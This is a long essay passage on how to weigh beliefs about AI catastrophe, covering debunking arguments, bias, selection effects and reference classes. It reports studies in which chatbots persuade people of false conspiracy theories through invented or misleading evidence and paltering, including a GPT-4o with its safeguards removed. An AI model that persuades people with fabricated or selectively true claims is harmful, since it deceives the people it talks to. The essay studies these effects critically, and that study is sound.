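On internet forums about AI risk, people often give two figures: an "independent impression", which is the credence they would have if they set aside what other people think, and an all-things-considered estimate, which takes account of other people's opinions and how reliable they are. Someone might report an impression of 40% and an estimate of 10%. They believe the 10%, and would use it to place a bet or decide how much to give to alignment research, so they aren't level-splitting, even though it looks similar. A level-splitter would bet on the 40% while doubting that the evidence supported it.

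People report their impressions so that others don't count the same opinion several times. Suppose three friends have impressions of 40%, 10% and 10%. If they share these figures and weight them equally, they all arrive at 20%. But suppose they speak in turn, and each announces the average of their own impression and the figures they have already heard. The first says 40%, the second 25% and the third 25%. A newcomer who took these for three independent opinions and averaged them would get 30%.

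## Explaining beliefs away by their causes (debunking arguments)

An independent impression leaves out other people's opinions, but other people may still have caused it. A reader who first heard the case for AI catastrophe from colleagues in San Francisco might think catastrophe much less probable if they had worked in another city. Critics make this point when they tell believers "you only think that because all your friends do", and believers make it about critics who work for AI companies.

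The philosopher G. A. Cohen had the same worry about himself. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, largely because Europe sounded more exciting. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. The distinction separates statements that are true because of what they mean ("all bachelors are unmarried") from statements whose truth depends on how the world is. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) uses Cohen's case to ask when learning the cause of a belief should make someone less confident in it.

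### Causes that don't track the truth

*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane 2011) sets out the standard form of a debunking argument. The first premise is that some factor explains why a person believes a claim. The second is that this factor doesn't track the truth, meaning roughly that it would have produced the belief whether or not the claim was true. The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified. A belief chosen by tossing a coin is a clear example.

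A debunking argument concerns only whether a person is justified in believing something. According to one speculation, Karl Marx developed his theory of alienation because an agonising skin disease made him loathe himself. Even if that were true, it wouldn't show that the theory is false. To find that out, one would have to examine the reasons Marx gave. Someone who treats a claim's origin as a refutation of it commits what philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

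A debunking argument also has to avoid discrediting every belief. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a more gifted musician, so his modest musical talent is part of the reason he believed in relativity, but nobody thinks this counts against relativity. Every belief has some irrelevant causes like this. If one of them were enough to discredit a belief, nobody would be justified in believing anything, including that debunking arguments work. Kahane therefore requires that the irrelevant cause rule out any influence that tracks the truth. Few beliefs about AI would meet that condition, because most people who expect or dismiss catastrophe have also weighed some reasons.

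### Vavova's test

Vavova's solution also covers people who aren't sure whether an irrelevant cause affected them. She imagines an experiment in which participants watch a video and then read data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. One participant finds the data overwhelming evidence that pets help. The experimenters then tell her that hidden images in the video primed half the participants to find the data convincing, and that everyone in that half did. They won't tell her which half she was in.

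The participant can't reasonably reply that pet therapy works, that she believes it works, and that she was therefore lucky enough not to be primed. An experimenter who has read the same data can still trust her own reading of it, because it is only a bare possibility that someone primed her too, whereas the participant has evidence of a 50% chance that something distorted her judgement.

Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. As under Independence, that reason can't rely on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. She rejects a stricter rule that would require people to revise whenever they lack independent reason to think they are reliable. That rule would make people doubt nearly everything, because nobody has independent reason to think they aren't a brain in a vat.

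Cohen should worry even under the milder rule. He thought Oxford and Harvard were equally good at training philosophers. If there is a fact of the matter about the distinction, one of the schools was teaching its students the wrong view, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. He would have been in a better position if Harvard's leading philosopher had been a spellbinding guru and Oxford's a bore, because students are more likely to adopt a guru's opinions uncritically.

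The two rules have very different consequences for a reader of the catastrophe argument. Nobody has a record of judging claims about human extinction correctly, so the stricter rule would take away most people's confidence either way about whether AI will be catastrophic. Under Vavova's rule, the fact that persuasive arguments *can* mislead is a bare possibility, like the experimenter's, and requires no change. The reader has to revise only if they have evidence that arguments of this kind often mislead people like them.

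Oddly, the milder rule can exempt the people whose beliefs are most entrenched. Vavova imagines a version of Cohen whose other beliefs all rest on the analytic/synthetic distinction. If he set the distinction aside, he would have nothing left with which to judge his own reliability, so her rule doesn't tell him to revise. Someone who had rebuilt their entire outlook around AI catastrophe could claim the same exemption. But real people rarely go that far. Even a very committed believer can ask whether their friends agree with one another too readily, without assuming anything about AI.

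Roger White has argued that worries like Cohen's are really worries about disagreement, in which case the conciliatory view would already cover them. Vavova replies that if a dictator had brainwashed everyone into the same belief, nobody would disagree, but anyone who learned of the brainwashing would still have reason to doubt the belief. Debunking arguments can therefore apply even in a close-knit group whose members all agree about AI.

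### Who stays to hear the whole case

People who expect AI catastrophe have spent years writing arguments for that view and answering objections. People who think the idea is silly usually work on something else, so for a long time hardly anyone worked as hard on the opposite case. A fair-minded newcomer who compared the two would have found the case for catastrophe better developed even if it was wrong. Newcomers also hear only the arguments that others thought worth repeating, and people may repeat a frightening argument whether or not it is sound.

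Christian apologists have a similar advantage, because more people defend Christianity full time than attack it, and they have an answer to every common objection. But biologists who argue with creationists are right, and they also have an answer for everything. When one side has more people making its case, having more answers is weak evidence that it is right, but the imbalance doesn't suggest that it is wrong. The imbalance over AI has also shrunk since critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor began to set out their case at length.

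The economist Philip Trammell described a similar effect on audiences in a post that *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes and applies to AI risk. Someone hears an unusual claim and a first round of arguments for it. If they aren't impressed, they stop there. If they are, they raise their remaining objections and hear a second round, and so on. How convincing each round seems depends partly on its actual strength and partly on chance.

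Suppose 1,000 people start listening to a five-step argument, and a fifth of those who hear each step find it unconvincing and leave.

| Step | Listeners | Leave unconvinced | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| 2 | 800 | 160 | 640 |
| 3 | 640 | 128 | 512 |
| 4 | 512 | 102 | 410 |
| 5 | 410 | 82 | 328 |

The 328 people who remain all believe the claim, and would do so whether or not it was true. They also have good reason to feel secure, because whichever step a sceptic rejected, they can correctly reply that four out of five people who heard that step accepted it. Yet 672 of the original 1,000, about two-thirds, rejected the case at some step.

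The number of people who stay could be evidence, but nobody counts those who put the book down after one chapter. If true claims lost only a tenth of their readers at each step, about 590 people would remain instead of 328, so a claim that kept that many would deserve more credit. But an outsider sees only the agreement among those who finished, which is complete in both cases and so has a likelihood ratio of 1.

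Philosophers may be subject to the same filter. Most think that Robert Nozick's "experience machine" refutes the view that only pleasure matters, because people wouldn't want to spend their lives plugged into a machine that gave them any pleasant experiences they liked. Kahane cites Tim Mulgan's observation that many undergraduates don't find this convincing, and that few of them go on to become philosophers.

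Some evidence fits Trammell's account of AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. We would expect this result if unconvinced people stopped reading early, but also if the arguments were good and convinced most people who learned them, so the survey does little to decide between the two explanations.

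The poor quality of some objections is similarly ambiguous evidence. In a comment on Noosphere89's post, Raemon describes holding back from the case for AI risk for some time, for fear of being taken in by clever arguers. Raemon's mind changed over about four years, partly because the critics seemed not to understand the main points. Noosphere89 agrees that this is some evidence but thinks the filter limits its strength. People who left after the first step of the argument never heard the later ones, so their objections to those steps will probably be poor even if the conclusion is false.

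The same filter affects people who aren't worried. An engineer who becomes convinced that AI will kill everyone may resign, as Coxon did, or never apply. The people who remain at AI companies will then be calmer, on average, than the whole group that considered working there, so their calm is no better evidence than the agreement of the 328.

### Salaries, careers and comfort

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has made the fullest attempt to explain why people doubt the danger of AI. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), he compares these doubts to climate change denial and to the tobacco industry's assurances that cigarettes were safe. He points out that many AI researchers' salaries, reputations and stock options depend on AI development continuing unhindered. He also mentions optimism bias, the tendency to think that bad things are less likely to happen to oneself, and suggests that some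 people reject the idea of superintelligence because it threatens their self-worth. He thinks other sceptics are experts in the wrong subject or haven't read the literature, and he complains that people listen to web developers such as Cegłowski about AI when they would never ask one about cancer.

His best point is about money. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes how industries facing regulation have promoted biased science to cast doubt on the risks of their products. It also reports that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent article on AI policy, including a vice president of AI research at Meta, had commercial ties that the article didn't disclose. These ties are a reason to give its authors' opinions less weight, whatever one thinks about AI, though they don't show that the article was wrong.

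In *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, Worsnip explains why even sincere people should worry about interests like these. He imagines a billionaire who has studied the question and honestly concluded from sophisticated arguments that income tax is theft. Psychologists have found that motivated reasoning, in which a wish to believe something affects how people gather and weigh evidence, is common among people of all political views and levels of education. Motivated reasoning would have led the billionaire to exactly this conclusion. Unbiased reasoning could have done so too, but that would be somewhat coincidental. He therefore has evidence that he overrates his arguments, and Worsnip thinks this should make him less confident. An AI developer with stock options who has concluded that the danger is negligible is in much the same position.

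The billionaire can't solve this problem by going over his arguments again. Motivated reasoning usually works without people noticing, by making the evidence they like seem stronger than it is, and it can distort his second review too. Worsnip therefore objects to applying the steadfast view to convenient beliefs. Nearly everyone who tries to follow it will keep their belief, including those whose evidence doesn't support it.

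Eyal Tal argues that the billionaire should ignore such warnings. If his belief is rational, a warning that it is irrational is misleading, and if it is irrational, the warning is superfluous because he should already have given the belief up. Worsnip replies that only someone who never made mistakes could safely ignore the warning. Even if it is superfluous in this sense, it can still help the billionaire, who may not have noticed that his evidence is weak.

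Worsnip also thinks a disagreement is more suspicious when it follows people's interests than when opinions are scattered at random, because the pattern suggests motivated reasoning on both sides. Expecting AI to kill everyone is uncomfortable, but it can also be convenient for someone whose job, friends and sense of purpose depend on the danger being real. A safety researcher who has spent ten years on the problem would find it awkward to discover that there was no danger, as awkward as a developer would find evidence of a real one.

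Discrediting an opinion by pointing to commercial interest is harder than it looks, because people use commercial interest to explain opposite opinions. Anthropic's critics say it leads the company to exaggerate the danger, while Yampolskiy says it leads companies to play the danger down to avoid regulation. Both could be right about different companies. But someone who would have blamed money whatever a company's employees said hasn't shown which way money distorts those employees' opinions. Vavova notes that people can't properly correct for an influence without knowing how it has affected them. The most anyone can do is give the employees' opinions less weight.

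Yampolskiy's comparison with climate denial is weaker than his point about money. Climate scientists have many measurements, so it needs a special explanation when a well-informed person rejects their conclusions. Yampolskiy describes AI sceptics as doubting the "scientific consensus of the AI Safety community", but people mostly join that community because they already think there is a danger, so Trammell's filter would produce a consensus there whether or not they were right. Yampolskiy concedes that the evidence about future superintelligent systems is weaker, since nobody can test a system that doesn't exist. He therefore calls doubts about them scepticism and reserves "denialism" for dismissing the risks of AI systems already in use.

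### Bias in other people and in oneself

Most people find it much easier to see these motives in their opponents than in themselves. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, asks when it is reasonable to dismiss someone's opinion as biased. In an easy case he borrows from Christensen, a man at a school music contest insists that Aksel played better than Kirsten, and then turns out to be Aksel's father. The other listeners may discount his opinion because they knew before the contest that parents tend to overrate their children. Even here, they ought to check for anything that might offset the bias, such as the father being a professional contest judge specially trained to be fair to his own students.

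People often take a shortcut instead. They reason that one side must be biased and that, since they aren't, it must be the other. The philosopher Richard Fumerton admits that he reasons somewhat like this about colleagues who disagree with him, and that he thinks he knows himself better than many of them know themselves. He grants that this risks making him sound like "a bit of a jerk".

Ballantyne's reply relies on research into the bias blind spot. People judge others by their behaviour but judge themselves by introspection, which misses most biases. They also tend to assume that they see the world as it is, so any well-informed person who disagrees must be biased. In one experiment, American and Canadian students who opposed the US president's decision to invade Iraq attributed more self-interest to him than students who supported it did. And people like to think well of themselves. In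 a study from the 1970s, 94% of college teachers rated their own work as above average.

Trying to correct for bias may not help much. Psychologists often recommend arguing against one's own first judgement, but trying harder to do this sometimes makes people more convinced that they were right. A reader who looks for objections to the catastrophe argument and finds none convincing may become more confident without becoming more reliable.

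Anyone who accuses an opponent of bias also has to check whether the same charge applies to themselves. If it does, Ballantyne warns, the strategy "will explode in our hands" and discredit both sides. For example, a safety researcher who dismisses a developer's opinion because of the developer's career gives the developer an equally good reason to dismiss the researcher's.

Some charges in the AI debate do much better on Vavova's test than others. A financial stake gives independent reason to expect error, because there is evidence from psychology and from other industries that such stakes distort people's judgement. There is also independent reason to expect error when someone came to a belief among people who all shared it and would have thought less of anyone who didn't. Trammell's filter passes the test as a reason to distrust a group's agreement, but it isn't a reason to think any particular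 member reasoned badly.

Other charges only identify a possible cause of a belief. Cegłowski compares belief in superintelligence to a religion, and Yampolskiy says that members of sceptics' organisations, such as Shermer, doubt things by profession. Some believers may want a substitute for religion, and some sceptics may doubt out of habit, but a belief that meets an emotional need can be true, and habitual doubters are sometimes right. Such stories are also easy to make up about anyone. One could say that sceptics can't bear to imagine the end of the world, or that believers enjoy being among the few who saw it coming. Without evidence that such motives affected the person in question and tend to lead people to false conclusions, these stories show only that the person could be wrong.

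Discomfort is a less clear-cut case. Optimism bias gives everyone a slight reason to suspect that they underrate the danger. Gowers has a stronger reason, because he knows he dreaded what he would have to do if he came to believe in it. An outsider who guesses that another sceptic feels the same dread has much weaker grounds for suspecting that the sceptic underrates the danger.

### When both sides have suspect motives

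The good charges apply to people on both sides, and they make those people's opinions weaker evidence. Suppose an impartial expert would call AI dangerous 80% of the time if it was dangerous and 20% of the time if it wasn't. The expert's warning would have a likelihood ratio of 4 and would raise a reader's probability that AI is dangerous from 10% to about 31%. Now suppose half of all safety researchers are impartial and the other half would issue a warning whatever the facts were. A warning from a safety researcher is then 90% likely if AI is dangerous and 60% likely if it isn't. The likelihood ratio drops to 1.5, and the reader's probability rises from 10% to only about 14%.

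If half of the scientists at AI companies would likewise offer reassurance whatever the facts were, their reassurance loses just as much of its value as evidence. A reader who hears one warning and one reassurance ends up back at 10%, as they would have if two impartial experts had disagreed. Discovering bias on both sides therefore makes no difference to a reader who had listened to both equally, but it matters a good deal to someone who had listened to only one.

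People who speak against their own interests are an exception. In this example, only the impartial half of the company scientists would issue a warning, so a warning from one of them keeps its full likelihood ratio of 4. Coxon's warning came with a resignation, so this is a reason to take it seriously. The case for Hubinger's warning is less clear, because if the critics are right that alarm is good for Anthropic's business, his warning didn't go against his employer's interests.

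Even after being discounted, the warning raised the reader's estimate from 10% to 14%. Showing that a witness may be biased can cancel the effect of their testimony, but it can't make the testimony evidence for the opposite conclusion. Kahane makes the same point about debunking in general, that undermining a belief gives nobody a reason to think it is false. A sceptic who proves that believers are subject to groupthink therefore hasn't shown that AI is safe, nor has a believer shown that it is dangerous by exposing sceptics' financial interests.

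The first-order evidence stays as strong as it was. The errors made by the AI models that Hägele and colleagues tested did not depend on who paid for the experiment or what the researchers hoped to find. Money can affect which experiments people run and which results they publish, so it helps to know whether anyone with different interests has repeated the work. Readers can often find that out without guessing at anyone's motives.

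In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) examined the reasons people give for their opinions about AI, rather than their motives. They used several language models to extract the premises behind opinions expressed in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Speakers who disagreed about extinction mostly differed over forecasts and causal claims, and rarely over present facts or values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both think human extinction would be unacceptable and agree about what AI can do at present, but they differ over how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun expects personal AI assistants to block manipulation by other AI systems, as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks controlling a superintelligence forever is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine. These public reasons may not be what originally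 convinced either man, but a reader can still consider whether an AI assistant would work like a spam filter.

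## How often convincing arguments turn out to be wrong

Comparing LeCun's reasons with Yampolskiy's helps only people who can tell good reasons from bad ones. Researchers have recently tested this ability in tens of thousands of people, using chatbots as the persuaders. Researchers can have the same chatbot argue for a true claim with one person and a false claim with another.

### Political arguments

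*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest test. About 77,000 British adults chatted for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position out of 100 before and after, and the conversations raised it by an average of about nine points compared with a control group. Among people contacted again a month after talking to GPT-4o, more than a third of the effect remained.

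Models were most persuasive when they used facts, or what looked like facts. Models instructed to provide plenty of evidence were 27% more persuasive than models instructed only to be as persuasive as possible. Instructing models to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than instructing them only to be persuasive, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Training could raise persuasiveness more, by as much as 51%. In the most successful method, a model drafted at least a dozen replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

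The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and rated 81% of them accurate. But the changes that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to give a lot of evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% without that instruction. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by about 16 points and make 22 checkable claims per conversation, almost 30% of them inaccurate.

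The false claims may not be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make up evidence, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across the whole study, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. People seem to have responded to the amount of apparent evidence, and a model that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes may run out of true ones. This is a reason not to be too impressed by the length of a list, including a list of ten arguments that AI is an existential risk.

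Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, reported similar results in *Nature* the same month. Their chatbots argued for one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, and shifted voters' preferences by more than video adverts usually do. According to Nature Asia, facts and evidence about policy worked better than talk about personality, and in all three countries the models that backed right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. The participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, so the effects may differ in a real campaign.

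Neither study measured how often people accept false conclusions. Most of the questions were about what a government should do or whom to vote for, and fact-checkers can't mark the answers true or false. They can check the claims in an argument, but the accuracy of those claims doesn't determine whether the conclusion is true. Applying Bayes' rule requires knowing how often arguments for false conclusions convince people, and the share of claims that were inaccurate (19%) doesn't measure that. A shift of nine points is also much less than being convinced.

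### Arguments for and against conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories make a better test because most of them are false. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo argued with people who believed one, using evidence that addressed each person's own reasons. Their belief fell by about 20% and was still lower two months later. *Science* issued an expression of concern about the study after the researchers found inconsistencies in their data, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The researchers released corrected data in September 2026, which cover 2,044 people in the main analyses and still show a fall of about 20%.

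Later experiments extended the result. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tried the method on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. Those with the strongest beliefs changed their minds the most, though they also had the furthest to move. In *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, Uko (2026) reported that chatbots can also weaken belief in conspiracy theories that are still emerging.

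These experiments are encouraging because they show that good evidence can move even committed believers, but the chatbots were arguing for true conclusions. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested how almost 4,000 Americans responded to arguments for false ones. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for the theory with a randomly chosen half of them and against it with the others. The researchers' fact-checking system rated about 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so a chatbot that argued for a theory was nearly always defending a falsehood.

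| Model | Average rise in belief when it argued for the theory (points out of 100) | Average fall when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

The false side did about as well as the true side, except where the researchers insisted on accuracy. Another model, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory it was instructed to defend, so belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

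In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as slightly stronger than the arguments against them (4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.8). For these people, finding an argument strong was, if anything, a slight sign that its conclusion was false. Large changes of mind were a better guide to the truth. Of the people who heard the case against a theory, 16% moved at least 40 points towards the chatbot's side, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. A shift that large was therefore about 2.3 times as likely when the chatbot was defending the truth, which is a modest likelihood ratio. This figure may be a little high, because participants began at 55 on average and had more room to fall than to rise.

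Lies explain only part of the false side's success. When GPT-4o was told to use only accurate claims, its arguments for conspiracy theories lost about two-thirds of their effect, partly because it sometimes started setting out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. But belief still rose by almost five points. In the two experiments without that instruction, the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by about 11 points. The researchers call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression, for example by leaving out context. A reader could confirm every experiment cited in a book about AI risk, whether it warns of catastrophe or says there is nothing to worry about, and still be misled if the author had left out contrary experiments.

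Corrections helped a great deal. One participant started out 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. That confidence rose to 99% after the chatbot argued for the theory, then fell to 10% after a second conversation that rebutted the chatbot's false claims. On average, people who heard the case for a conspiracy theory and then the correction believed the theory less than they had at the start. When people had heard the case against a theory, correcting any false claims in it did not undo the drop in their belief.

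In this respect the participants did better than the young Alexander, who changed his mind with every new reply about Velikovsky. But they had help from the researchers, who could look up which of the chatbot's claims were false and told the participants that it had misled them. Nobody can do the same for the reader of a book about human extinction.

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, predicts that this problem will get worse because AI will become far more persuasive than people and may not become equally truthful. If so, the spread of AI-written arguments will give people less reason to trust the beliefs they form by listening to arguments, much as learning that a red lamp is shining on a wall gives them less reason to believe the wall is red. A reader can already ask a chatbot for the best case for AI catastrophe and then for the best case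 against it. If both are impressive, that may be better evidence of the chatbot's skill at arguing than of how risky AI is.

### How well safety researchers judge proposals

Elections and conspiracy theories are very different subjects from alignment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides the closest measurement, testing how well people and AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four reading each proposal. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

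Before these discussions, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher agreed 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Agreement was no better after discussion, at 49%, but it rose to 68% when the first researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues always compared a researcher with members of the other pair, so this higher agreement wasn't simply the result of partners persuading each other. Strong confidence was therefore a useful sign, but researchers reported it for fewer than a fifth of the preferences.

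Baig and colleagues built a test for AI models from 92 pairs of proposals, keeping only pairs in which a researcher confidently preferred one and the scores clearly differed. They estimated that other experienced researchers would agree with the researcher's preference 77% of the time. The best model tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the rest did little or no better than chance.

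These figures measure agreement with experts, not truth. Nobody knows which of the proposals would do most to make AI safer, so the answer key consists of one researcher's opinions, and all ten researchers came from two organisations. Still, agreement gives a rough idea of how accurate the researchers could be. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, that every researcher picks it with the same probability *p*, and that they make their mistakes independently. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

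agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

If agreement is 53%, *p* is about 62%. The true figure is lower if the researchers tend to make the same mistakes, as people with similar training often do.

The researchers might do better with more time. They had about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion, and a LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* thought that was too little to form a considered opinion. In 17% of the disagreements, one of the researchers had misread the text, and more time would have helped with that. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, and 21% came from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. People who argue about AI catastrophe disagree about similar things, and they wouldn't necessarily agree after a month of reading.

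### *The Population Bomb* and *AI 2027*

None of these experiments shows how often large-scale predictions of disaster come true. In *The Doom Franchise* (2026), Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares forecasts of AI catastrophe with two famous warnings about population growth. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) supported similar fears with a computer simulation called World3. Recht says people in the Bay Area who expect AI to kill everyone reason in the same way, by pointing to something that grows exponentially and warning what will happen if the growth continues. He thinks charts and simulations give such predictions an "illusory objectivity".

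Ehrlich was wrong. Terrible famines occurred in the 1970s, but world food production grew faster than population, partly thanks to new varieties of wheat such as Borlaug's. *The Limits to Growth* is less clearly wrong, because it predicted that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years if trends continued, and that deadline is still decades away.

Ehrlich extended one trend and underestimated what people would do about it. Readers of the catastrophe argument make the same mistake if they treat its conclusion as a forecast, because AI Impacts' version deliberately leaves out any further special action to prevent the catastrophe.

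Recht's other complaint fits poorly with this comparison. He says that scenarios such as *AI 2027* are "design documents, not forecasts", because they come from conversations with engineers and from speeches by executives and investors. In his view, companies are spending trillions of dollars to make the scenarios come true. If so, these forecasts have an advantage over Ehrlich's, because nobody was working to bring about the food shortages he predicted. But that advantage applies only to the parts of the scenarios that the companies plan. Recht claims that they want a machine god to rule the Earth, "either by killing us all or making us pets". Hubinger, who works at one of these companies, describes extinction as a danger to avoid. The companies plan to build very capable systems, but the two sides disagree about whether those systems would kill people.

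### Choosing a reference class

Recht takes an outside view by comparing AI forecasts with Ehrlich's. His reference class (the set of past cases used for comparison) is earlier warnings about population. Choosing a reference class is difficult because every case belongs to many classes with different records, which is known as the reference class problem. A 70-year-old marathon runner who smokes belongs with other 70-year-olds, other runners and other smokers, and each group has a different death rate. An insurer with enough data could look up the death rate for 70-year-old runners who smoke, but AI forecasters have no comparable record because we know of no earlier species that built machines cleverer than itself.

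Sceptics usually compare the catastrophe argument with predictions of the apocalypse. Every such prediction whose date has passed has been wrong. The followers of the American preacher William Miller, for example, expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. But Miller got his date from the Bible, as many such prophets have, so his failure is stronger evidence against that method than against an argument about how companies train machines.

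People who take the danger seriously prefer to compare warnings about AI with other warnings from experts about technology in their own field. Hinton's and Hubinger's warnings are of this kind, which has a much better record. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, and they were right. In the 1930s the physicist Leo Szilard saw that a nuclear chain reaction might make powerful bombs possible, when Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, was calling talk of atomic power "moonshine". Other expert warnings were false, or at least nothing has yet borne them out. One was that the first atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. In the 1970s biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments for fear of creating new diseases. They later relaxed their rules, and the epidemics they feared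 haven't occurred.

We can't calculate a success rate from these examples, because they are famous cases and people have probably forgotten many expert warnings that came to nothing. A warning can also look like a false alarm because people acted on it and prevented the disaster. None of the experts who turned out to be right had predicted human extinction.

Forecasts of AI progress are a third possible class. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which was far too early. More recent forecasters have often expected progress to be slower than it was, as Pinker did about the trophies. Recht complains that readers are supposed to be impressed by how many correct forecasts people who predict AI doom have made, which suggests that they have made a fair number. But like the trend that Alexander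 cites against Pinker, this record provides little evidence about what goals superhuman AI would have.

A person can therefore make the catastrophe argument look foolish or prudent by choosing the reference class that suits them. It is better to choose by asking why the earlier predictions failed and whether the same thing could be going wrong now. The AI argument is unlikely to rest on misread scripture, but it could well extend a trend without allowing for how people will respond, or reflect pressure to agree in a group whose members all expect the same disaster. But checking for these faults requires examining the argument in detail, which the outside view was supposed to make unnecessary.

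### Predictions that nobody could see come true

The record of predicted apocalypses is also flawed because nobody would be left to add a correct prediction of human extinction to it. Any historian who counts such predictions will find that they all failed, even if some had a good chance of coming true.

People survive smaller disasters, so they can compare the predictions with what happened. The famine Ehrlich predicted didn't come, but virologists who had warned for years about a new pandemic were right in 2020. Such cases are a fairer test of people who predict disasters, though they involve different causes and much smaller claims than AI catastrophe does.

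The fact that no prediction of human extinction has come true is harder to interpret. Suppose serious people have predicted extinction 20 times, each time from a different cause. If such warnings are always baseless, humanity was certain to survive all 20. If each had a 10% chance of being right, humanity had only about a 12% chance of surviving them all (0.9 to the power of 20). Survival is then about eight times as likely if the warnings were baseless, so it seems to be good evidence that they were. The objection is that anyone able to do this calculation must have survived, so they are equally likely to observe survival under either hypothesis, and observing it favors neither.

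A thought experiment by the philosopher John Leslie suggests that this objection is too hasty. A firing squad of expert marksmen all shoot at a prisoner, and they all miss. The prisoner should surely suspect that they missed on purpose, even though he wouldn't be alive to wonder about it if they had hit him. By similar reasoning, humanity's survival is some evidence that the earlier warnings were baseless. Philosophers still disagree about how far this reasoning applies.

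Even if Leslie is right, the record gives us little reason to be confident that the next warning is false. If each of the 20 warnings had a 1% chance of being right, humanity would still have survived them all about 82% of the time. Survival would be only about 1.2 times as likely if the warnings were baseless, so it is weak evidence that the chance was zero rather than 1%.

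## How far confidence should fall when an argument is discounted

Discrediting the argument for AI catastrophe doesn't show that AI is safe. A reader who gives the argument no weight should return to the probability of catastrophe she would have given before hearing it, just as someone whose smoke alarm goes off at random should judge the chance of fire as if it hadn't sounded.

### Reasoning as an instrument

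In *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, Schoenfield applies this idea to a person's own thinking. Imagine an instrument that answers a question with "yes" or "no" and is right with probability *r*, whichever answer is correct. Someone who starts with a credence of *p* in "yes" and sees the instrument read "yes" should move to

*p* × *r* / (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*))

If the instrument does no better than chance, *r* and 1 − *r* are both 0.5, so they cancel and the credence stays at *p*. In Schoenfield's example, someone is 0.8 confident that the wall in the next room is red. She looks, sees red and becomes more confident, then learns that her colour vision is no better than chance in these conditions. Her credence should return to 0.8, or to 0.4 if that was where she started.

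Suppose a book about AI convinces two people, and both then learn that they judge such books no better than chance. They should return to their original estimates, 2% for one and 20% for the other, and so no longer agree. Readers whose judgement is somewhat better than chance can keep part of the change. If *r* is the share of such questions a reader gets right, a reader who began at 3% ends up at about 4% when *r* is 0.6 and about 22% when *r* is 0.9. Doubt can push readers below their starting point only if *r* is under 0.5, meaning that they are wrong more often than right.

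Schoenfield thinks this model breaks down for Aisha, the pilot short of oxygen, at least as philosophers usually describe her. The instrument in the wall case measures colour, whereas Aisha is supposed to doubt what it is rational to believe given her gauges. If her reasoning is treated as an instrument, its reading is "the gauges support *enough fuel*". When she learns that the instrument is useless, her credence in that claim should return to what it was before she reasoned. In Schoenfield's version, she starts at even odds on the fuel and should end there too. The model gives that result only if she also started at even odds on whether those gauge readings would support "enough fuel".

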